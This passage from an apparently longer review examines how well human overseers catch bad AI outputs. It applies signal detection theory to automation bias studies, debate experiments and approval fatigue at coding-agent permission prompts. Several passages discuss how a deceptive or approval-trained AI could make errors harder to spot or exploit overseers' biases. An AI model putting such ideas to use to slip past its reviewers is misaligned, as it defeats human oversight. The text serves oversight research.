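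The paper presents the loop as a possibility, and it is less well supported than the loss of skill. Much of the evidence for that loss comes from older kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and early studies, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI help. The paper responds to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a longer plan unfolds. This shows that overseeing agents is harder than using a search engine, but not that people cannot learn to do it.

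If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a person's ε can change. A company that measured its reviewers' error rate before introducing an agent would have to keep measuring it, because months of using the agent could raise it.

### Separating skill from suspicion

To find the cause of a miss, researchers first need to know whether the overseer failed to see a problem or was too reluctant to object. Signal detection theory offers a way to distinguish the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and Gaube and colleagues also treat AI monitoring as a signal detection task.

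The theory assumes that each output arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Bad outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some good outputs arouse more than some bad ones. The reviewer rejects any output that raises suspicion above a threshold.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between the average suspicion that bad outputs arouse and the average that good outputs arouse, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the reviewer's threshold for objecting lies above the midpoint between those averages. A reviewer with c = 0 favours neither accepting nor objecting. A reviewer with a positive c needs more suspicion before objecting, and one with a negative c needs less.

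Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but researchers can estimate both quantities from the hit rate, which is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good outputs that the reviewer rejects:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) about −1 and z(0.023) about −2. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) note in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its meaning.

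A reviewer who catches 84% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 16% of good ones has d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = −½[1 + (−1)] = 0. A second reviewer, who catches only 50% of bad outputs but wrongly rejects about 2% of good ones, has d′ = 0 − (−2) = 2 and c = −½[0 + (−2)] = 1. The second reviewer misses far more bad outputs but can tell good from bad just as well.

A third reviewer also catches 50% of bad outputs but wrongly rejects 16% of good ones, which gives a d′ of only 1. Judged by misses alone, the second and third reviewers look identical. They respond very differently to being told to be more suspicious:

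| Reviewer | d′ | c | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, balanced | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| Skilled, reluctant to object | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Less skilled | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 16% |
| Less skilled, told to be more suspicious | 1 | −0.5 | 84% | 50% |

Lowering the threshold raises the reluctant reviewer's hit rate from 50% to 84% and false-alarm rate from 2% to 16%. The less skilled reviewer can reach the same hit rate only by rejecting half of all good work. That reviewer needs something that raises d′, such as better information or training, whereas the reluctant one may need only different instructions or incentives.

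The same problem occurs in industrial quality control, where inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' criterion for calling an item faulty, even though the decline looks like failing attention. They add that this finding led to remedies that would have failed if the cause had been declining sensitivity.

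A reviewer who is reluctant to reject outputs may still be careful. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 outputs are bad. With sensitivity d′ = 2 and criterion c = 0, a reviewer catches about 17 of them but wrongly rejects about 155 good outputs. With c = 1, the reviewer catches 10 and wrongly rejects about 22. Someone trying to make as few mistakes as possible would set c close to 2 and catch only about 3 of the 20. An employer who rewards overall accuracy therefore encourages reviewers to let bad outputs through, even though one miss may do more harm than a hundred false alarms.

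### What the measures need, and what they have found

Both formulas need a false-alarm rate, which Anthropic's experiment with the 1,053 testers does not supply. The testers' hit rate was 13.6%. If they would refuse 1% of harmless commands, d′ would be about 1.2, which suggests some skill and a great reluctance to refuse. If they would refuse 10%, d′ would be about 0.2, meaning they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Warning them to be more careful would help in the first case but do little good in the second.

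The theory also assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for good and bad outputs. Researchers cannot test that assumption with simple accept-or-reject decisions, so they have to collect graded ratings. If the assumption is false, a change in willingness to object can look like a change in skill.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to study how AI advice affects people. They asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence before deciding that a theme was present, which comparing accuracy alone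 would not have shown. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so professional reviewers might behave differently.

Measuring the criterion can also correct a wrong guess about the cause of errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detailed account of an AI's work makes its overseer gullible. The overseers were five AI models checking restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. They caught at least 99% of the planted errors however detailed the account was. The problem was false alarms. As the accounts became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

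Chen and colleagues then found that in about 60% of false alarms, the model's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name eliminated that reason and sharply reduced false alarms, though some models still rejected much correct work. Telling the models to be less trusting, the obvious remedy for gullibility, would have made this problem worse. The evidence against each planted error was always visible, so the experiment does not show how well the models would catch an error that someone had hidden.

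### Errors that nobody has listed

The main objection to starting from the overseer is that a list of known biases covers only the errors people have already noticed, and a capable AI could find others. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes that do not resemble human ones, so a reviewer's experience of colleagues' mistakes may be a poor guide to them.

Irving and Askell noted in 2019 that what matters is how well judges perform when the debaters play as well as possible. If the liars in an experiment are unpractised, honest debaters may win and the method will look safe, even though better liars would have beaten it. Experts are especially doubtful stand-ins for a deceptive AI because most of them have practised only telling the truth. Irving and Askell worried most that experiments would lead researchers to accept a method that does not work.

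Signal detection theory has the same weakness, because d′ depends on the outputs as well as on the reviewer. The skilled, balanced reviewer catches 84% of bad outputs. Suppose training teaches an AI to make its bad outputs look more normal, so that the average suspicion they arouse is only half a standard deviation above that of good outputs, instead of two. The reviewer is as careful as before and keeps the same threshold, but now catches only 31%, which no test on the original outputs would have predicted.

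One reply is that modelling the overseer doesn't have to mean listing errors. Latent conditions can be fixed without knowing which mistake they would have led to, and a rested reviewer with enough time and information is probably harder to fool in both familiar and unfamiliar ways. Reason cites research by other social scientists who found that, on aircraft carriers and in nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres with few accidents, staff rehearse known failures and also try hard to imagine new ones.

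Experiments on people can also include an attacker. UK AISI cites OpenAI's human debate studies from 2020, in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or obfuscated arguments. Human debaters exposed these weaknesses without a capable AI, five years before the prover-estimator protocol offered a way to counter obfuscated arguments. The proposal *Can we trust the judge?* would build known cognitive biases into the training of an adversarial debater and use signal detection theory to model the judge. This debater might find new ways to exploit a known bias, but it would be less likely to reveal a bias that wasn't built in.

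These replies work best for errors caused by haste, fatigue or poor information. They work less well against an argument that no human debater would think of and that would mislead even a rested, well-informed judge. Irving and Askell's fallback was to stop AI systems from answering questions that people cannot judge, but developers can do this only for questions they already know people cannot judge.

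## Do overseers err without an adversary?

If the victim-side view is right, overseers will accept bad work even when no AI has learned to exploit them. Researchers can test this by giving people a machine that is sometimes wrong by accident and counting how often they accept its mistakes.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It takes two forms. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence that it is wrong. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

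Psychologists first studied both in aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge or a map marker needed a response. Out of 100 such events, the aid gave no prompt on six and wrong advice on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the instruments never did.

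Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which it was silent, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. When the aid's advice contradicted the instruments, students followed the advice an average of 3.92 times out of six, and only one student never did. Students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, but it was right 94% of the time, so too much faith in it is a poor explanation for their errors. They may have looked at the gauges less often because the aid usually made looking unnecessary.

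The aid still helped on balance. Students with it handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They handled about 11 more events correctly among the 88 where the aid worked, and about 6 fewer among the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good if it failed on more than about 20% of events, assuming the students didn't respond by watching the gauges more closely.

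Experienced pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran simulated flights with pilots of highly automated aircraft. Attempts to make some pilots more accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. When describing their decisions, pilots were also likely to "remember" expected warning signs that had never appeared.

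### Questioning an AI that is usually right

Pilots can check an aid against their instruments, but someone judging an AI's answer to a legal question may have no check as reliable. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated how likely they thought each answer was to be correct, questioned OpenAI's chat model GPT-3.5, and then stated their probabilities again. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They also received tips on cross-examining it, such as restarting the conversation to see whether its answer changed.

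Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its first answer every time. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though by less. The average shift would take an undecided person to about 82% confidence in a right answer and 69% in a wrong one.

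Each participant had one question on which the model was wrong, which makes 192 cases, and in 72 of them the participant ended up with the right answer anyway. The overall accuracy of 71% then gives approximate figures for the other questions:

| Participant's final answer | Model was right (576 cases) | Model was wrong (192 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 470 | 72 |
| Wrong or undecided | about 105 | 120 |

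Participants gained 72 correct answers by departing from the model's answer and lost about 105, so they did worse than the model. If departing from it counts as an objection, their sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) were both about 0.6, meaning they were poor at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones and reluctant to disagree with it. Making them more suspicious would not have been enough. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have caught 62% of the wrong answers but rejected 38% of the right ones, and their overall accuracy would have fallen to about 62%.

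Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. The combination typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner, but better than either alone when the person was stronger.

Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs confirmation. Reading both arguments made people's stated probabilities less accurate. Their average Brier score, which measures the gap between a stated probability and the truth (lower is better), was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others. The others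 had deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right, and they might lose this advantage with a less accurate model.

The researchers also told half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus, which had no significant effect. The bonus depended on whether another AI became much more accurate by imitating a participant's questioning, not on the participant's own answers, and nobody earned it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people would have judged better if they had been paid for being right.

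### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

The second study by Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them consult outside sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers first stated how likely they thought each of two answers was. They then read a long answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and revised their probabilities. After about 20 minutes of researching the question online without AI, they gave their probabilities once more. One group also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

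People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, so neither group did better than GPT-4 alone. The list may have failed because it was not very good. Experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help. Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and their scores varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%.

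Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, after doing their research. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. For example, a wrong legal answer might contain four correct definitions and one mistaken inference. Someone who looked up the definitions would confirm all four, but this is little reason to trust the conclusion, because the definitions would be correct whether or not the conclusion was.

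Later participants also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, even though they could earn $15 for each correct answer on top of $17.50 for completing the question.

Another possible explanation is that easily found web pages are misleading on the questions GPT-4 gets wrong. People who had never seen its answer might then have reached the same wrong conclusion. A large group researching those questions without the AI's answer could settle this, but the study had only ten such people. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that research failed to correct people's errors than that their prior belief in the AI was the cause.

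If prior belief is the cause, the problem could arise before an overseer has seen any output. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned. That person may already expect the claim to be true, because the model is usually competent and their employer would like good news.

### Why an earlier experiment went better

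These results are more discouraging than those of the study that inspired them, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). In that experiment at Anthropic, people used an unreliable chat model to answer four-option multiple-choice questions. On difficult exam questions, people alone scored 57%, the model at its best scored 66%, and people using the model scored 75%. On questions about a short story, which people had to answer in five minutes without time to read the whole text, the corresponding scores were 49%, 67% and 77%.

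Bowman and colleagues called this a proof of concept and gave several reasons for caution. Only four people's results counted for each task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who had beaten the model without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers of a more capable AI would not. And they sometimes accepted plausible false claims from the model and then gave wrong answers with high confidence.

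Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data to find out why people with the model did so well. On the exam questions, participants averaged 4.5 turns of conversation when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. One would not expect this if people had succeeded mainly by cross-examining the model at length. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

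A rough calculation shows that this strategy could explain the result. Suppose people know the answers to 43% of the questions and guess on the rest, with a one in four chance of being right. They will score about 57%, as they did alone. Now suppose that, instead of guessing, they accept the answers of a model that is right 57% of the time, which was this model's score when asked directly. Their score becomes

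0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75,

which is what they achieved with the model. The close match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that the model does equally well on the questions people know and the ones they don't. But it shows that people can beat the model without ever detecting a mistake in its reasoning. They need only know some things that it doesn't, and this advantage disappears once the model knows everything they know.

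The evidence that people used this strategy is indirect. Hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people used. The pattern also did not appear in the questions about stories, on which people with the model beat the model alone. Participants could ask the model for a quotation and then look for it in the story. This check worked because the AI had not written the story and the story definitely contained the relevant facts. Web research on an obscure legal question may not turn up such a source. Recchia and colleagues warn that their null results apply only to the simple methods they tested and are little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

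### Accepting or rejecting suggestions

Many overseers never ask an AI questions and only accept or reject its suggestions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and the worker decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, basing the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made on the same task. They scored the workers' answers on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

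Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other characteristics of the workers. The extra effort seems to have changed people's readiness to object more than their ability to spot mistakes. A developer at a permission prompt may face a similar incentive, since approving a command takes a moment while refusing it can mean finding another way to do the job.

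A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of workers had no meaningful effect. The researchers also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, but this hardly affected how workers judged the rest. Workers with less favourable attitudes to AI missed fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. This finding is a correlation among the 44% of workers who had also completed a survey about their attitudes.

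The kind of mistake mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of mistyped or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of mistakes that they had to understand the task's rules to recognise. Since most workers missed these, a majority vote would usually miss them too. The workers' errors were systematic even though the researchers had modelled the wrong suggestions on mistakes language models had made by accident.

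It is less clear whether deference to the AI caused these errors, because no group did the task without suggestions. Workers needed specialist knowledge to see that one suggestion was correct, and 79% rejected it. Misunderstanding the rules probably explains these rejections, since deference would have led workers to accept the suggestion. However, Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people correcting machine suggestions made more systematic errors than people annotating from scratch, whose errors were more random.

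### When experts change a correct answer

A better way to identify automation bias is to record a person's judgement before the AI gives its advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from an AI that counted cells. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

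The AI reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a common DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right changed to a wrong answer that agreed with the AI's. In 29, an expert who had been wrong changed to a right answer. Wrong answers here could affect treatment, since overestimating the share of tumour cells can lead to a test that misses a mutation.

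In most of these reversals, experts combined the AI's estimate with their own rather than accepting it blindly. On average, experts gave their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. An expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would therefore end up at roughly 29%, on the other side of the threshold. Time pressure did not make reversals more common, with 19 in each condition, but it raised their average error from 19 to 28 percentage points, although 19 cases are too few to be confident about this increase. More experienced professionals relied less on the AI.

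The 7% figure could be too low or too high as a measure of automation bias. It is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the rate would be higher if it counted only cases where a wrong AI could have misled a correct expert. But experts often disagree about tumour cell percentages, and some would probably have changed their answers after two weeks without any advice. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. Still, the rate is similar to the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies.

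### What chance errors leave open

The flight simulator and the pathology study are the clearest evidence for the victim-side view. Nobody had trained either machine to win people's approval, yet people made mistakes by following them. The chat models are a less clear test because developers had trained them on human ratings, which may have made their wrong answers more convincing even though nobody intended to mislead the participants.

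A proponent of the attacker-side model can reply that all of these mistakes were accidents, many of them by models that are now several generations old. An AI that chose its errors to be convincing would probably do more damage, because it would give people fewer clues to the right answer. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people were right in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) despite the model's wrong initial answer. In 20 of those 72, the model had argued for the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught the model in a contradiction or worked out the answer by combining several of its replies. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a competently deceptive model, or against one whose mistaken beliefs were consistent. If a model that consistently defended its wrong answer had prevented all 60 of these successes, people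 would have been right in 12 cases, or 6%.

Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so deferring to them does less harm on average. But their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, and people who almost always see correct answers have less reason to check.

The reply therefore gives good reason not to treat any of these error rates as an upper limit, since training can change the mix of mistakes an AI makes. If half of an AI's mistakes were mistyped figures and half were misapplied rules, workers like those in Beck and colleagues' experiment would catch about 57% of them. If training for approval left only the misapplied rules, they would catch 31%. But the reply does not show that overseers need an adversary to go wrong. In this example, the AI would be exploiting a weakness the workers already had.

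## Does checking decline with volume?

In most of the experiments described so far, people made only a few judgements each, and wrong outputs were common. A developer supervising a coding agent may answer hundreds of permission prompts in a day, nearly all of them harmless. Psychologists have long known that people get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them, and that they miss a larger share of those events when the events are rarer. If both findings apply to permission prompts, a person could approve a dangerous command because so many safe ones came before it.

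### Rare faults in a long stream

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked for research on why radar operators missed signals. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of such research, reports that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

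Researchers still disagree about what declines. Of two 1963 studies, one attributed the decline to a stricter criterion and the other to a loss of sensitivity. The review also discusses the simpler possibility that people stop attending part of the time. This is hard to tell apart from the other two explanations. Suppose a reviewer catches 84% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 16% of good ones (d′ = 2, c = 0), then starts approving half of all outputs without looking. The rates fall to 42% and 8%, which gives a d′ of 1.2 and a c of 0.8. The reviewer seems to have become both less sensitive and more reluctant to object, although neither has changed for the outputs they actually check.

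People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even without a long session, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original finding by Wolfe and colleagues, that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looking for illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security staff.

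People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare mostly because they change their criterion for reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in criterion, so the average shift may be overestimated. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed more of the effect to inattention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

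Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A developer using an agent gets similar feedback, because almost every approved command works as expected. This could produce approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person handles many similar approval requests. But none of these experiments involved permission prompts, and reading a command is a different task from searching an image.

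### One dangerous prompt per session

In Anthropic's experiment, a more direct test, 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused a planted dangerous command. The company's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved. It allowed only 6 that testers refused.

People refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116), so 110 commands got past both. The commands that the check missed were probably harder for people to catch too. Stopping every command that either the person or the check rejected would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

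The 89% figure is for commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic found that when the check missed dangerous real actions, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 128 prompts built around these harder cases, in which the user's aim is clear but the scope or risk of the action is not.

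The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell as the session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

### Did the testers tire?

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so although the fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, the two rates come from different people. Anthropic writes that the swap came "partway through each session", but does not say whether the research vendor that ran the sessions chose the moment at random, or how many testers saw the command late.

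Without random timing, the testers who saw a late swap may have differed from the rest in other ways. Suppose careful testers refuse 25% of dangerous commands and careless ones 5%, however long they have been working. If 60% of the testers who saw an early swap are careful, and none of those who saw a late one are, the refusal rate falls from 17% to 5% even though nobody has tired. This could happen if careless testers approve prompts faster and so get through more of them. Random timing would not fully solve the problem, because only a session with more than 50 prompts can contain a swap after the fiftieth. A better design would give every tester the same number of prompts and randomise the position of the dangerous one.

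Even if fatigue caused the whole fall, it explains only a small share of the misses. At the early rate of 17%, about 179 of the 1,053 testers would have refused instead of 143, leaving 874 approvals rather than the 910 that Anthropic recorded. Testers therefore mostly failed to refuse even near the start of the session. They may have formed the habit in earlier work with agents, in which case volume would still be the cause, but the experiment cannot show this.

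The testers had little of their own to lose, and Anthropic had a product to justify. People paid to finish a task may also hurry more as it goes on. Anthropic offers some evidence from real work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

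### Weak discrimination or reluctance to object

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of what went wrong. Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary work. Treating that 3% as the false-alarm rate gives

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) ≈ −1.10 + 1.88 ≈ 0.8

c = −½[z(0.136) + z(0.03)] ≈ −½(−1.10 − 1.88) ≈ 1.5.

On these figures, people were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and also very reluctant to object. Without that reluctance (the same d′ but a neutral criterion), they would stop about 65% of dangerous commands but also refuse about 35% of harmless ones, which would make the agent almost unusable.

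This is only an illustration, because one rate comes from testers in a paid study and the other, the 3%, comes from customers doing their own work. Some of the prompts those customers rejected may also have been dangerous, and a user can reject a safe command because they want something else done.

The same method shows why the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to interpret. Assume that testers refused 3% of harmless prompts early in the session. What happened to their skill then depends on how many harmless prompts they refused later:

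| | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless prompts refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Late, if testers are less able to spot danger | 5% | 3% | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Late, if testers are only more reluctant to object | 5% | 0.5% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Late, if testers read only three prompts in ten | 5% | 0.9% | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The missing refusal rate for harmless prompts would help show whether testers had lost the ability to spot danger. It would be less useful for distinguishing reluctance from not reading, since both would produce nearly the same numbers. Recording how long each prompt stayed on the screen might help more with that.

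### Approving prompts but rejecting plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a user may reject a safe plan in favour of a different approach, whereas most individual commands leave little to disagree with. Still, the rejection rate for plans makes it unlikely that users have stopped reading what the agent writes.

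An earlier article from Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for permission prompts. The rise to 97% doesn't necessarily mean users became less careful, because the agents and the mix of prompts may also have changed. Approval rates also leave out people who have stopped answering prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions now start in a mode that bypasses the prompts.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so awareness of the risk is evidently not enough to prevent it. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and heavier users may both hear of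 more incidents and approve more prompts.

People may also make poor decisions because a prompt lacks the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports involve both problems). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains. Showing fewer prompts would reduce fatigue, but even a rested developer could not tell from this prompt what the script would do.

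### Missing faults in only six tasks

People can also miss faults that are neither rare nor buried in a long session. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first solution was correct in one task, failed the supplied tests in another, and contained a silent defect in the third, meaning a mistake that the tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

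Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required tests, but the extra work often had little chance of finding the defect. In 23 cases it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Task-specific checks could also miss the defect. One billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the mistake, because the balance should be zero. Entering a charge and a cancellation would test a real requirement but leave the mistake hidden. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in 5 of those they did not recognise what it meant.

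Success depended on skill, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Success rates on individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

Performance improved during the experiment, the opposite of what we would expect from fatigue. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Between the rounds they saw how their first three solutions had performed, and one participant reported suspecting "a trap in the questions" after that. Participants did not check more often in the second round, but they chose better checks and understood the results better. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

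Seeing the agent fail may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that were separated from the failure by a correct solution. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

Feedback seems to have helped here, whereas in the visual search experiments it made people miss more targets. The two findings are compatible if feedback mainly teaches people how often to expect a fault. Targets were rare in the search experiments, while two thirds of the agent's first solutions in this one were wrong. A developer whose agent has been right 500 times in a row would learn to expect few faults, and an experiment with six tasks cannot show how carefully that developer would check the next solution.

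### Twice the output and no more reverts

The best evidence that volume might do little harm comes from a software company that doubled its output. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues can review before it joins the main code. By April 2026 active developers were writing an average of 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, declined slightly.

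Over the same period, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. The share that reviewers approved without comment stayed at about half.

Causes other than fatigue could explain this. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. That pattern is consistent with reviewers having a fixed amount of time for careful review, which covers a smaller share of the work as the total grows. The company also chose to send more pull requests to AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% to 84%. And reviewers did not simply approve AI-written code. Pull requests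 labelled as AI-written were about as likely to receive human review as others by the same author in the same month, and they took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

The flat revert rate is reassuring only to the extent that reverts measure missed faults. A fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of the faulty ones. Then 20 get through, and if colleagues later notice and revert half of those, the revert rate is 1%. Now suppose reviewers catch only 30%, so 35 get through. If people also read less of the code after it merges and revert only 10 of the 35, the revert rate is still 1%, although 75% more faults have reached the product.

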